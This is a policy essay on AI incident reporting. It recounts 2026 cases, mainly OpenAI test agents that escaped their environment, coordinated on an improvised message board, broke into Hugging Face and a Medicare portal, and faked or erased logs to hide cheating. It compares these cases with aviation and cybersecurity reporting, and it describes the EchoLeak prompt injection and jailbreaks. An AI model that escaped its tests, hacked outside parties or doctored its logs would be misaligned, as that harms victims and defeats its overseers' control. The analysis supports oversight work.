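In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got onto the internet on 8 July and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that agents had improvised a message board inside OpenAI's systems, that around 1,200 agents had found it, and that 700 joined the attack.

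Hugging Face noticed the break-in first and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. An alert about OpenAI's own systems followed on 19 July. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

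OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July they found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, and on 6 July OpenAI told its supplier about the flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The supplier, which could fix the flaw, had heard about it within about a day, but the significance of the agents' messages had not reached the OpenAI leaders responsible for incident response.

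The Medicare breach happened earlier but came to light later. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates it to 18 June, when an OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company discovered the breach in August and told the authorities in September through a general email address. Prime Minister Albanese made the breach public at the United Nations on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

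In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the breach and its response. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI conceded it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

The facts are less certain in the incident involving RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. On 11 September independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May, partly by trying to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used it for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports both accounts but not when OpenAI learned of the activity.

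In October, Anthropic disclosed its mistaken visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the applications.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected party or government heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew of the break-in; OpenAI told it of the link on 20 July |
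| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May | Unclear | Unclear; researchers went public on 11 September |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | Unclear; public in October |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October |

In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the breach and then about another month to report it. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, it would have shortened only the second delay.

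Google was also slow to disclose an incident. Its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### Which incidents met a definition

The table applies the EU, Californian and US federal definitions to the five incidents. Except for California's answer on Hugging Face, the entries are interpretations of the rules, not official decisions.

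| Incident | EU "serious incident" | California "critical safety incident" | US federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Disputed; OpenAI reported it | No, according to state officials; arguable | Yes |
| Medicare portal | Disputed | Probably not | Yes |
| RubyGems | Disputed, as are the facts; no formal report | Probably not | Yes, if the researchers are right |
| Visa applications | Probably not | No | Yes |
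| False police tip | Probably not | No | Probably |

The federal definition covers the most incidents but has the least force. It comes from voluntary guidance that the agencies published in October, after all five incidents had happened. Other American laws leave a similar gap. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and state laws require notice when certain personal data leaks. But *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if nobody has yet been harmed.

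It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack meets California's definition of an incident. Nobody died or was injured, so most of the definition does not apply. But the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or alter message logs to hide their cheating, and Mission Local reports that agents in the attack faked parts of their own activity logs.

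The public broadcaster KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and this one measured hacking skill, so it may not apply. Even if it doesn't, a developer would still have to decide that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely, and it has little reason to reach that conclusion about its own model.

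In Europe, the dispute over the Hugging Face attack is about whether an intrusion without lasting damage can be a serious incident. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises another doubt, about whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing at all. This could matter more in the long run, because developers run their models with fewer safeguards in testing. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the same test. A law that covered only released models would not cover testing, where the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches occurred.

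### How the authorities responded

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in California's Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law does not require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That limit is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but the attack involved hundreds of agents evading their developer's control, which is close to the danger the law was supposed to provide warning of. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

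State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have covered the attack. Wiener has an obvious interest in saying so, though the bill's annual outside audits might at least have led someone to ask about the warnings in May. Newsom's office replied that the state designed SB 53 to be updated as threats changed. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

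OpenAI also changed its position. Its leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). According to another state office, OpenAI did not have to report the incident. The two positions are legally consistent, since a company can be liable for an event that falls below a reporting threshold.

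The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Euronews reports that the EU is also investigating Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations.

A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, since it reported only the most severe of the three incidents.

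This is some evidence against the idea that companies will report doubtful cases because reporting has few downsides for them. If OpenAI's account of the RubyGems case is right, however, there may have been nothing serious to report. The Commission could resolve some of this uncertainty by saying publicly whether it thinks either case was reportable. Earlier in September it had only urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

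Australia had no AI-specific reporting duty to enforce and relied on public pressure. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, described the company as contrite but noted that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was absent. Albanese had called OpenAI constructive and open since the breach became public. There were also delays on the government's side, according to emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

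### What developers have promised to disclose

Because the laws covered so few of these incidents, much depended on the developers' own policies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, looked for serious-incident reporting frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found none, although OpenAI told the institute it had internal procedures for AI safety incidents.

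By May 2026 OpenAI had published more detail in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Staff investigate a possible incident and then analyse whether any law requires the company to report it. Every company subject to a reporting law has to make this decision, but OpenAI makes it using evidence that no regulator can see. If it decides that an incident is not reportable, officials may never learn of the decision and so may never check it.

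The German website incident led OpenAI to go further. It confirmed the incident and said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had by then known for weeks and said nothing. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which explains how it will track, investigate and disclose misaligned behaviour, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) also describes a new process for reporting safety problems inside the company.

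The framework covers behaviour that no law yet requires OpenAI to disclose, and other developers can learn from the published cases. But it is voluntary, so OpenAI chooses which cases qualify and how quickly to publish them, and it can relax its own deadlines without breaking any law. Journalists and employees can still hold the company to its public promise.

OpenAI has also promised to change the procedures that failed before the Hugging Face attack. It will define which behaviour staff must escalate, and who can pause a test or decide to notify an affected party. These changes may do more than a publication policy, because in May and June the people who saw the warning signs did not get them to anyone who would stop the agents.

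Developers also have a way to warn one another. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws in frontier models, such as ways around their safeguards;
- threats of unauthorised access to the models or manipulation of them;
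- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including skill at cyberattacks and the ability to act autonomously.

Companies may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their tests or incident plans. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* says the agreement has led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute found the details of the agreement's use unclear.

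An agent that escapes from a test could fall under the agreement's third category. But the agreement does not seem to have led other developers to search for similar escapes before the summer. They found theirs after the Hugging Face attack became public, 16 months after signing. The agreement also does not help the victims, because Hugging Face, RubyGems, Services Australia and the Philadelphia police are not members. The Forum is considering sharing information with governments, but has so far piloted information sharing only among its own companies.

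### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September, Zaheed Kara of GovAI proposed seven changes to the American state laws and the EU rules. The table pairs each proposal with a relevant event from 2026.

| Recommendation | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | OpenAI found agents in control of an internal service six days before they broke into Hugging Face |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches both involved models in training or testing |
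| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI decided what outside investigators could examine |
| Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions reliably | Hugging Face announced its break-in four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Some models tried to erase or alter records of their cheating |
| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | California sued OpenAI after it had published a detailed account |
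| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | OpenAI wrote its own plan, and the EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely |

The case for independent investigation is especially strong. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, examine the Hugging Face attack, and their 91-page analysis explained much about how the agents had worked together. But they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and fixed the problem. They could also examine only a short period of activity, which Mission Local gives as 26 June to 13 July and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warnings in May. An official investigator with legal powers could examine those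 warnings without the company's agreement.

Near-miss reports might have helped prevent the attack, but only if they had come early enough. If a law had given OpenAI 72 hours to report what it found on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet. Officials would then have had three days before the break-in. A report in late May would have given them about six weeks. They would also have needed to recognise that messages between agents in a test environment were worrying, which OpenAI's own staff had failed to do.

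The Frontier Model Forum objects to broad reporting duties. It argues that officials would receive so many reports that they would miss the important ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. It would rather have companies share near misses and other early warnings voluntarily. It also worries that companies will share less with one another if doing so could oblige them to report to a regulator.

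As an industry body, it has an interest in lighter rules, but its concern about volume is reasonable. According to KQED, nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models in development have misbehaved without the company disclosing it, so officials cannot predict how many reports a broad duty would bring. Still, the warnings in May and June weaken the case for relying on voluntary sharing, because they did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents or other companies to check theirs. A narrower duty would meet part of the objection. It could require a report whenever an agent reaches the internet without permission or takes administrator-level control of a system, and leave lesser anomalies to the Forum. That rule would have required OpenAI to report in May.

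The Forum also wants deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. It correctly argues that a company can seldom explain the cause of a failure within days. But the Medicare breach shows the danger of delaying the first notice until the analysis is done, since OpenAI waited to finish its investigation while Services Australia knew nothing. A short first notice that gives no cause, followed by a fuller report, would provide early warning and leave time for analysis.

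Legal exposure is harder to deal with because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report can also be used as evidence against the company. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed that OpenAI published its technical report in August and faced a lawsuit from California in November.

But OpenAI could not have kept the attack secret for long. Hugging Face had already announced it, and its investigators had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal systems among the evidence. A company has a stronger incentive to stay silent when the victim has noticed nothing, as in the Medicare case. Better attribution would make silence riskier, and a safe harbour would reduce the consequences of reporting, so the two recommendations would work better together. The safe harbour would still need limits, because a company protected from every consequence of an attack it reported would have less reason to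 prevent one.

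## Comparison with aviation reporting

People who design AI reporting rules often look to aviation as a model. Aviation authorities learn about failures from mandatory reports of certain events, independent investigations into the causes of accidents, and confidential voluntary reports of mistakes that might otherwise stay hidden. American pilots have had a safe harbour for reporting their own mistakes since the 1970s.

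### Mandatory reports and accident investigations

In the European Union, pilots, air traffic controllers, engineers and other aviation staff have 72 hours to report any event on an official list, which includes many near misses. Their employers then have 72 hours to pass the reports to the authorities. In the United States, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, of any accident and of some serious incidents, including certain near collisions.

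The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each appoint a representative to take part. Under Annex 13, the only purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own decisions may have contributed to the accident. Police and courts can pursue those responsible separately, but Annex 13 limits their access to cockpit recordings and witness statements.

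Aviation investigators look for causes well beyond the pilot's last mistake. One common method, described in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and the organisation's habits and decisions. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) points out that the NTSB can recommend safety measures but can't order anyone to adopt them. In aviation, that power belongs to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

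### Confidential reports to NASA

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The FAA responded by asking the space agency NASA to run a reporting system that staff at every airline could use. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA, which can't punish pilots, receives the reports. NASA's ASRS newsletter, *CALLBACK*, lists four principles for the system: it is voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent.

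Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use a report, or anything it learns from one, to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from radar or a controller. In that case it can record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet all these conditions, which the FAA sets out in an advisory circular:

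- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they learned of it or should have.

Pilots therefore have a reason to report even when they know that radar has recorded their mistake. NASA received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the aviation news service AIN (2025). NASA does not verify the reports. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, staff remove identifying details before publishing the reporters' accounts and pass important information to authorities who can investigate.

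The principle behind such protection is called "just culture". Employers and regulators do not punish front-line staff for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but they do act on gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. *Just Culture*, published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes the same limits. Some evidence suggests that the principle affects what people report. *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories* (2025) found through interviews that 15 laboratory workers, whose safety systems had no such rule, were extremely reluctant to report incidents. The study compared them with only five aviation workers, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect.

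### From a near collision to an alert

Suppose a private pilot near a busy airport confuses two landmarks on her chart and flies into the path of a descending airliner. The airliner's collision-avoidance system issues an instruction to climb, and the aircraft pass 300 feet apart.

1. The airline crew tell the controller and their company, which notifies the NTSB. The controller files a separate report.
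2. The private pilot, worried about her licence, sends NASA a report within 10 days. She explains how she confused the landmarks, which nobody else knows.
3. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone her with questions. They then remove her name and return a date-stamped slip, which she can use as proof that she reported in time.
4. An analyst searches the database and finds nine other pilots who confused the same landmarks.
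5. NASA alerts the FAA, which checks the problem and changes the chart. NASA's newsletter warns other pilots.

The FAA needed the pilot's report to learn why she flew where she did, because radar would have shown only her route. It gave up the chance to punish her, and her report led to a better chart.

Incident reporting prevents accidents only if someone acts on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB found 85 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within 1,500 feet of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These encounters were on record before the crash, but the helicopter route stayed open until after it.

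### Where the chain breaks for an AI agent

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased AI agent on a programming task. The agent finds a hospital's password in an old file and tries to log in to the hospital's booking system, but the test network blocks the connection. An engineer sees the attempt in a log the next morning.

| Step | Near collision | AI agent's near miss |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing it | Two crews, a controller and an automatic warning | One engineer, who happened to read the log |
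| Duty to report | Yes | None in the EU or the United States |
| Voluntary channel | NASA, with protection from penalties | Federal agencies, with no safe harbour |
| Comparing similar cases | NASA's analysts | No body with a clear duty to do it |
| Warning others | FAA action and a newsletter | The company decides |

The reporting process first fails at the duty to report. The EU's AI Act does not cover near misses, and the American state laws would not apply because nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer.

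Most other countries have no rule on reporting serious AI incidents. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares four areas of AI governance and finds that rules are most often missing for serious incidents. Of its 105 records on the subject, 78 confirm that a rule is absent. Only two of Britain's 44 provisions across the four areas concern incident reporting.

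The developer could still tell the US agencies voluntarily, since the event probably fits their definition of a near miss. But the company would take a legal risk, and the agencies have not promised to look for similar cases or warn other developers. The engineer has even less reason to come forward if she left the password file there herself. California protects employees from retaliation for reporting serious risks, but that is not a promise to leave their own honest mistakes unpunished.

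### How far the comparison holds

McGregor's *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, notes that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while people can apply AI anywhere. A fault in one Airbus model is likely to matter to every operator of that model, and regulators can order them all to fix it. A hospital, however, may learn nothing from a fault in software that reviews housing claims.

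AI models also change quickly. Annex 13 gives investigators about a year to finish their final report, and by then a developer might have replaced the model they were studying. Quick changes can also make fixes faster. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every customer at once, while airlines may need years to refit a fleet.

The safe harbour is harder to copy. Pilots need a licence to work, so the FAA's promise not to suspend it is valuable to them. AI engineers don't need a licence, and their employers mostly fear lawsuits from people who were harmed, which a regulator can't waive. The FAA's separate programme for companies is a closer model than ASRS. An airline can usually avoid a fine if it discloses its own violation before the FAA discovers it and then fixes the cause. But that programme doesn't protect companies from private lawsuits either.

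Another important difference is that aircraft carry flight recorders. The law specifies what they must record, and official investigators take charge of them after a crash. An AI agent's logs belong to the company, which may soon delete them. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage altogether. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Google's cloud platform requires 60 days of logging for some highly capable models. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover the Medicare breach. Under a 30-day policy, the evidence would already have been deleted, though OpenAI may keep its own research logs for longer.

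Unlike aviation investigators, AI investigators can rerun a failure if they have the same version of the model, the same settings and the full inputs. They can also read the reasoning that many models write out before acting, although it does not always reflect how the model reached its decision.

Aviation officials know how many flights take place, so they can calculate accident rates. They can sometimes also estimate how many incidents go unreported. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that 91 per cent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Nobody can make a similar estimate for AI agents that leave their test environments.

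Aviation also has a treaty that settles which country investigates when several are involved. Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have led the investigation of the Medicare breach, and American officials would have had a right to take part. In practice, Australia depended heavily on OpenAI's account of what its own model had done.

### Whether reporting made flying safer

Many people in aviation are convinced that reporting saves lives. Powel, the head of safety data management at the EU's aviation safety agency, calls occurrence reporting "enormously effective" in the presentation *AI and Data 4 Safety* and says it is part of the reason deaths have fallen since the 1970s. McGregor likewise credits shared accident records with much of the improvement. Both know the field and their judgements are plausible, but neither separates the effect of reporting from everything else that changed.

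After the TWA crash, the FAA also required airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. If fewer airliners then hit mountains, either the device or the reporting system could explain the decline. Over the following decades, airlines got more reliable engines, collision-avoidance systems and better flight simulators.

The number of reports doesn't show whether safety has improved. When reports to another voluntary aviation programme fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but warned that employees might simply have stopped taking part, according to AIN. Dixon and Frase offer some evidence on outcomes from medicine. New York used mandatory hospital reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body. Reported cases then fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, but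 with numbers this small, the fall could easily be due to chance.

The best argument for reporting is that engineers need to know what to fix. In the invented near collision, the new chart made flying safer, but the FAA would not have known to change the old one without the pilot's report. It is therefore hard to say how much reporting and engineering each contributed. Similarly, AI incident reports will be of little use unless developers can correct the faults they reveal.

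### Separating reports from liability

In a 2026 article on the AI Act, the legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis proposes separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigation authorities. Ansari, who summarises the proposal, thinks companies, regulators and investigators should be separate institutions, because otherwise companies may suppress reports or officials may politicise them. The EU's AI Office currently receives developers' reports, investigates them and can fine the developers.

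The main objection is that victims may need the reports as evidence. When an airliner crashes on an international flight, a treaty makes the airline liable to passengers' families up to a set amount, even if it was not at fault. The families can get some compensation without the investigators' findings. Someone harmed by an AI agent usually has no such right, and the developer's report may be the best evidence of what happened.

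A narrower safe harbour would meet much of this objection. It could protect only the report itself, not the logs, emails and witnesses behind it. It could also exclude gross negligence, as aviation's does, and require the company to tell the victims. Developers might find this protection too weak to change their behaviour. A pilot scheme of the kind GovAI recommends could test this.

### An independent investigator

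Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid system for AI. Companies would have to report certain incidents, staff and organisations could voluntarily report other incidents, and the public, including journalists, would have its own easy way to report. All reports would include the same basic information so that officials could compare them across industries. An independent agency would investigate the most significant incidents, and developers would have to design their systems to make such investigations possible.

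There is reasonable evidence that a mandate brings in more reports. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it made reporting compulsory in 2021, it recorded 522 crashes involving automated driving features in less than two years. A comparison of hospital reporting systems provides weaker evidence. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 events over about five years, while a national voluntary system received 176 from the state. However, hospitals were asked to report only the most serious events to the voluntary system.

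The agency would be difficult to staff. The NTSB's aviation investigators can spend their careers on aircraft, but an AI investigator might face a wrong drug dose one month and a break-in by an agent the next. Many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies it would investigate. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests that existing regulators could deal with many of the risks that reports reveal, and that governments should look for gaps before creating new powers. Dixon and Frase worry that incidents would fall between the regulators' areas of responsibility.

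Dividing the work can address both concerns. A medical regulator is better placed than a general AI agency to investigate a hospital chatbot. But no existing regulator specialises in AI agents that escape their developer's control, so a small investigative body could start with those cases. It would have few at first and could borrow specialists when it needed them.

### A flight recorder for AI agents

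Investigators of any kind would need evidence. Ezell and colleagues list what developers should keep:

- activity logs, covering what went into and came out of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning;
- system records, such as the exact version, recent changes and how the developer trained the model, with access to the model itself in severe cases;
- tool records, showing which programs and accounts the agent could use, what it tried to do with them and what errors occurred.

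One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw but did not explain in its public notices why the assistant followed the instructions. An investigator would need the email, the assistant's intermediate steps and reasoning, and records of how Microsoft's defences worked before and after the repair. Without these, outsiders can't judge whether the repair would stop a slightly different email.

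The strongest objection to keeping similar records for AI agents is privacy. A flight recorder captures a crew at work for a few hours, but an AI agent's log may contain someone's medical questions, bank details and private messages. The longer a company keeps such logs, the more a thief or an overreaching official could learn from them. Dixon and Frase add that companies will resist if the records expose trade secrets.

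Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a limited period and extend that period if someone needs to investigate. Developers could keep logs longer where mistakes are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money. Incident reports would contain only edited extracts, and investigators could request the rest. The proposal is a sensible compromise, but it doesn't work for customers whose agreements prevent the developer from storing anything. A rule could let those customers keep the logs on their own systems and require them to hand over the relevant parts after a serious incident.

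## Comparison with cybersecurity reporting

In cybersecurity, an incident report describes an attack and comes from the organisation attacked, while a vulnerability report describes a flaw in a product, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and often comes from an outside researcher. When an AI agent breaks into a company, both may be needed, but neither was designed to explain why the agent did it.

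### Incident reports from the organisation attacked

The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations such as power grid operators, hospitals and water companies to report significant incidents to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or another authority. They must report in stages.

| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether other countries could be affected |
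| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces of the attack |
| Final report | One month after the notification | A detailed description, the likely root cause, the remedies and any effects abroad |

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or "is capable of" causing, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. NIS2 therefore covers some events that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out. The CSIRT must reply to an early warning within 24 hours where possible, and give advice if the organisation asks for it, so a company under attack has a practical reason to report early.

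The American equivalent, CIRCIA, is not yet in operation. It will apply to many owners and operators of critical infrastructure in 16 sectors, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026). They will have 72 hours to report an incident once they reasonably believe it has occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 legal deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, according to Mascellino. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

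### How a software flaw gets a number

Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can read other patients' records in a hospital's booking software by changing a number in the web address. If she publishes this at once, criminals can use it before the hospital can protect itself. If she tells nobody, a criminal may find it anyway. Coordinated disclosure is the usual compromise:

1. She tells the software's maker privately and explains how to reproduce the flaw.
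2. They agree on an embargo, a period in which she stays silent while the maker writes a fix.
3. She or the maker requests a CVE number, an identifier that everyone can use for the same flaw. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The request goes to a numbering authority, which is often the maker itself. According to NIST, the description includes the type of flaw, the vendor and the affected code.
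4. The numbering authority decides whether the flaw qualifies and whether it is really several flaws. It can reserve a number before anything is public.
5. On the agreed date, the maker releases the fix and the authority publishes the record. Hospitals can then check whether they use the affected version.

If a software maker does not answer a vulnerability report, the researcher who sent it can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The CVE Program does not impose its own disclosure policy, so the length of the embargo before public disclosure varies.

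The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, that is, to read data, alter it or stop a system from working. To decide whether two faults need separate CVE numbers, the numbering authority considers whether the maker could fix each one independently.

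### Why AI flaws fit poorly

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. If a researcher reports one and the developer trains the model to refuse it, a reworded version may still work. It is hard to say whether this is the old flaw or a new one, because there is no faulty line of code to replace. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) notes that models lack the distinct exploited and unexploited states that software disclosure relies on.

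The CVE rules also advise against counting a bypass of an "inherently imperfect" detection or defence technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or badly implemented. On a literal reading, many jailbreaks would not receive a CVE identifier.

The same prompt may also work on models from different developers. Software makers that share a component have a similar problem, but they can trace the shared code, while two rival models may have no code in common. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want a way to send reports to every affected party, including suppliers of training data and companies that build on the model. For example, if an image model produces child sexual abuse imagery, the data suppliers should check whether their data contains real examples.

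AI flaws can also be hard to reproduce, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a jailbreak works once in 20 attempts on average, someone who tries it 10 times has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and would need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once. A useful report should therefore give the number of attempts as well as successes. Developers can also change a model on their own servers without telling users, and afterwards nobody outside the company can test the old version.

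CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of security flaws, is also hard to apply to AI incidents. It gives a flaw a base score from 0 to 10 that depends on how easily an attacker can exploit it and on the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. When a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a blood thinner, there is no attacker, and none of the three kinds of damage describes the patient's bleeding well. CVSS also has no obvious way to account for a failure that occurs once in 20 attempts. Longpre and colleagues consulted experts who wanted severity ratings to separate harm to individuals from harm to society.

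NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE numbers should generally go to applications and frameworks rather than to models. It considers bias, memorised training data and susceptibility to manipulation to be statistical properties of a model that application designers must guard against. Minutes of the CVE Board describe a draft guide in which the program's AI working group also found that most problems arise in applications. The guide covers prompt injection and bugs in how software loads a model file.

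This division is reasonable for a list meant mainly to tell people what to patch. EchoLeak, for example, was a flaw in an application, Microsoft's office assistant, and Microsoft could fix it there. But NVIDIA's position would leave model behaviour without a public record of its own, and application designers can't guard against a weakness that nobody has disclosed. A separate list for models may solve this problem.

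### One break-in and eight sets of rules

Suppose in March 2027 a large Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent tasked with finding the cheapest supplier of pumps. The agent exploits an unknown flaw in some remote-access software and enters the network of a water company that serves towns in the Netherlands and Ohio. The agent copies customers' names and addresses and crashes the billing system for a day. The water company notices on Tuesday and assumes the intruder is a criminal. The developer discovers the intrusion in its own logs the following Monday.

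| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Duty in this case |
|---|---|---|---|
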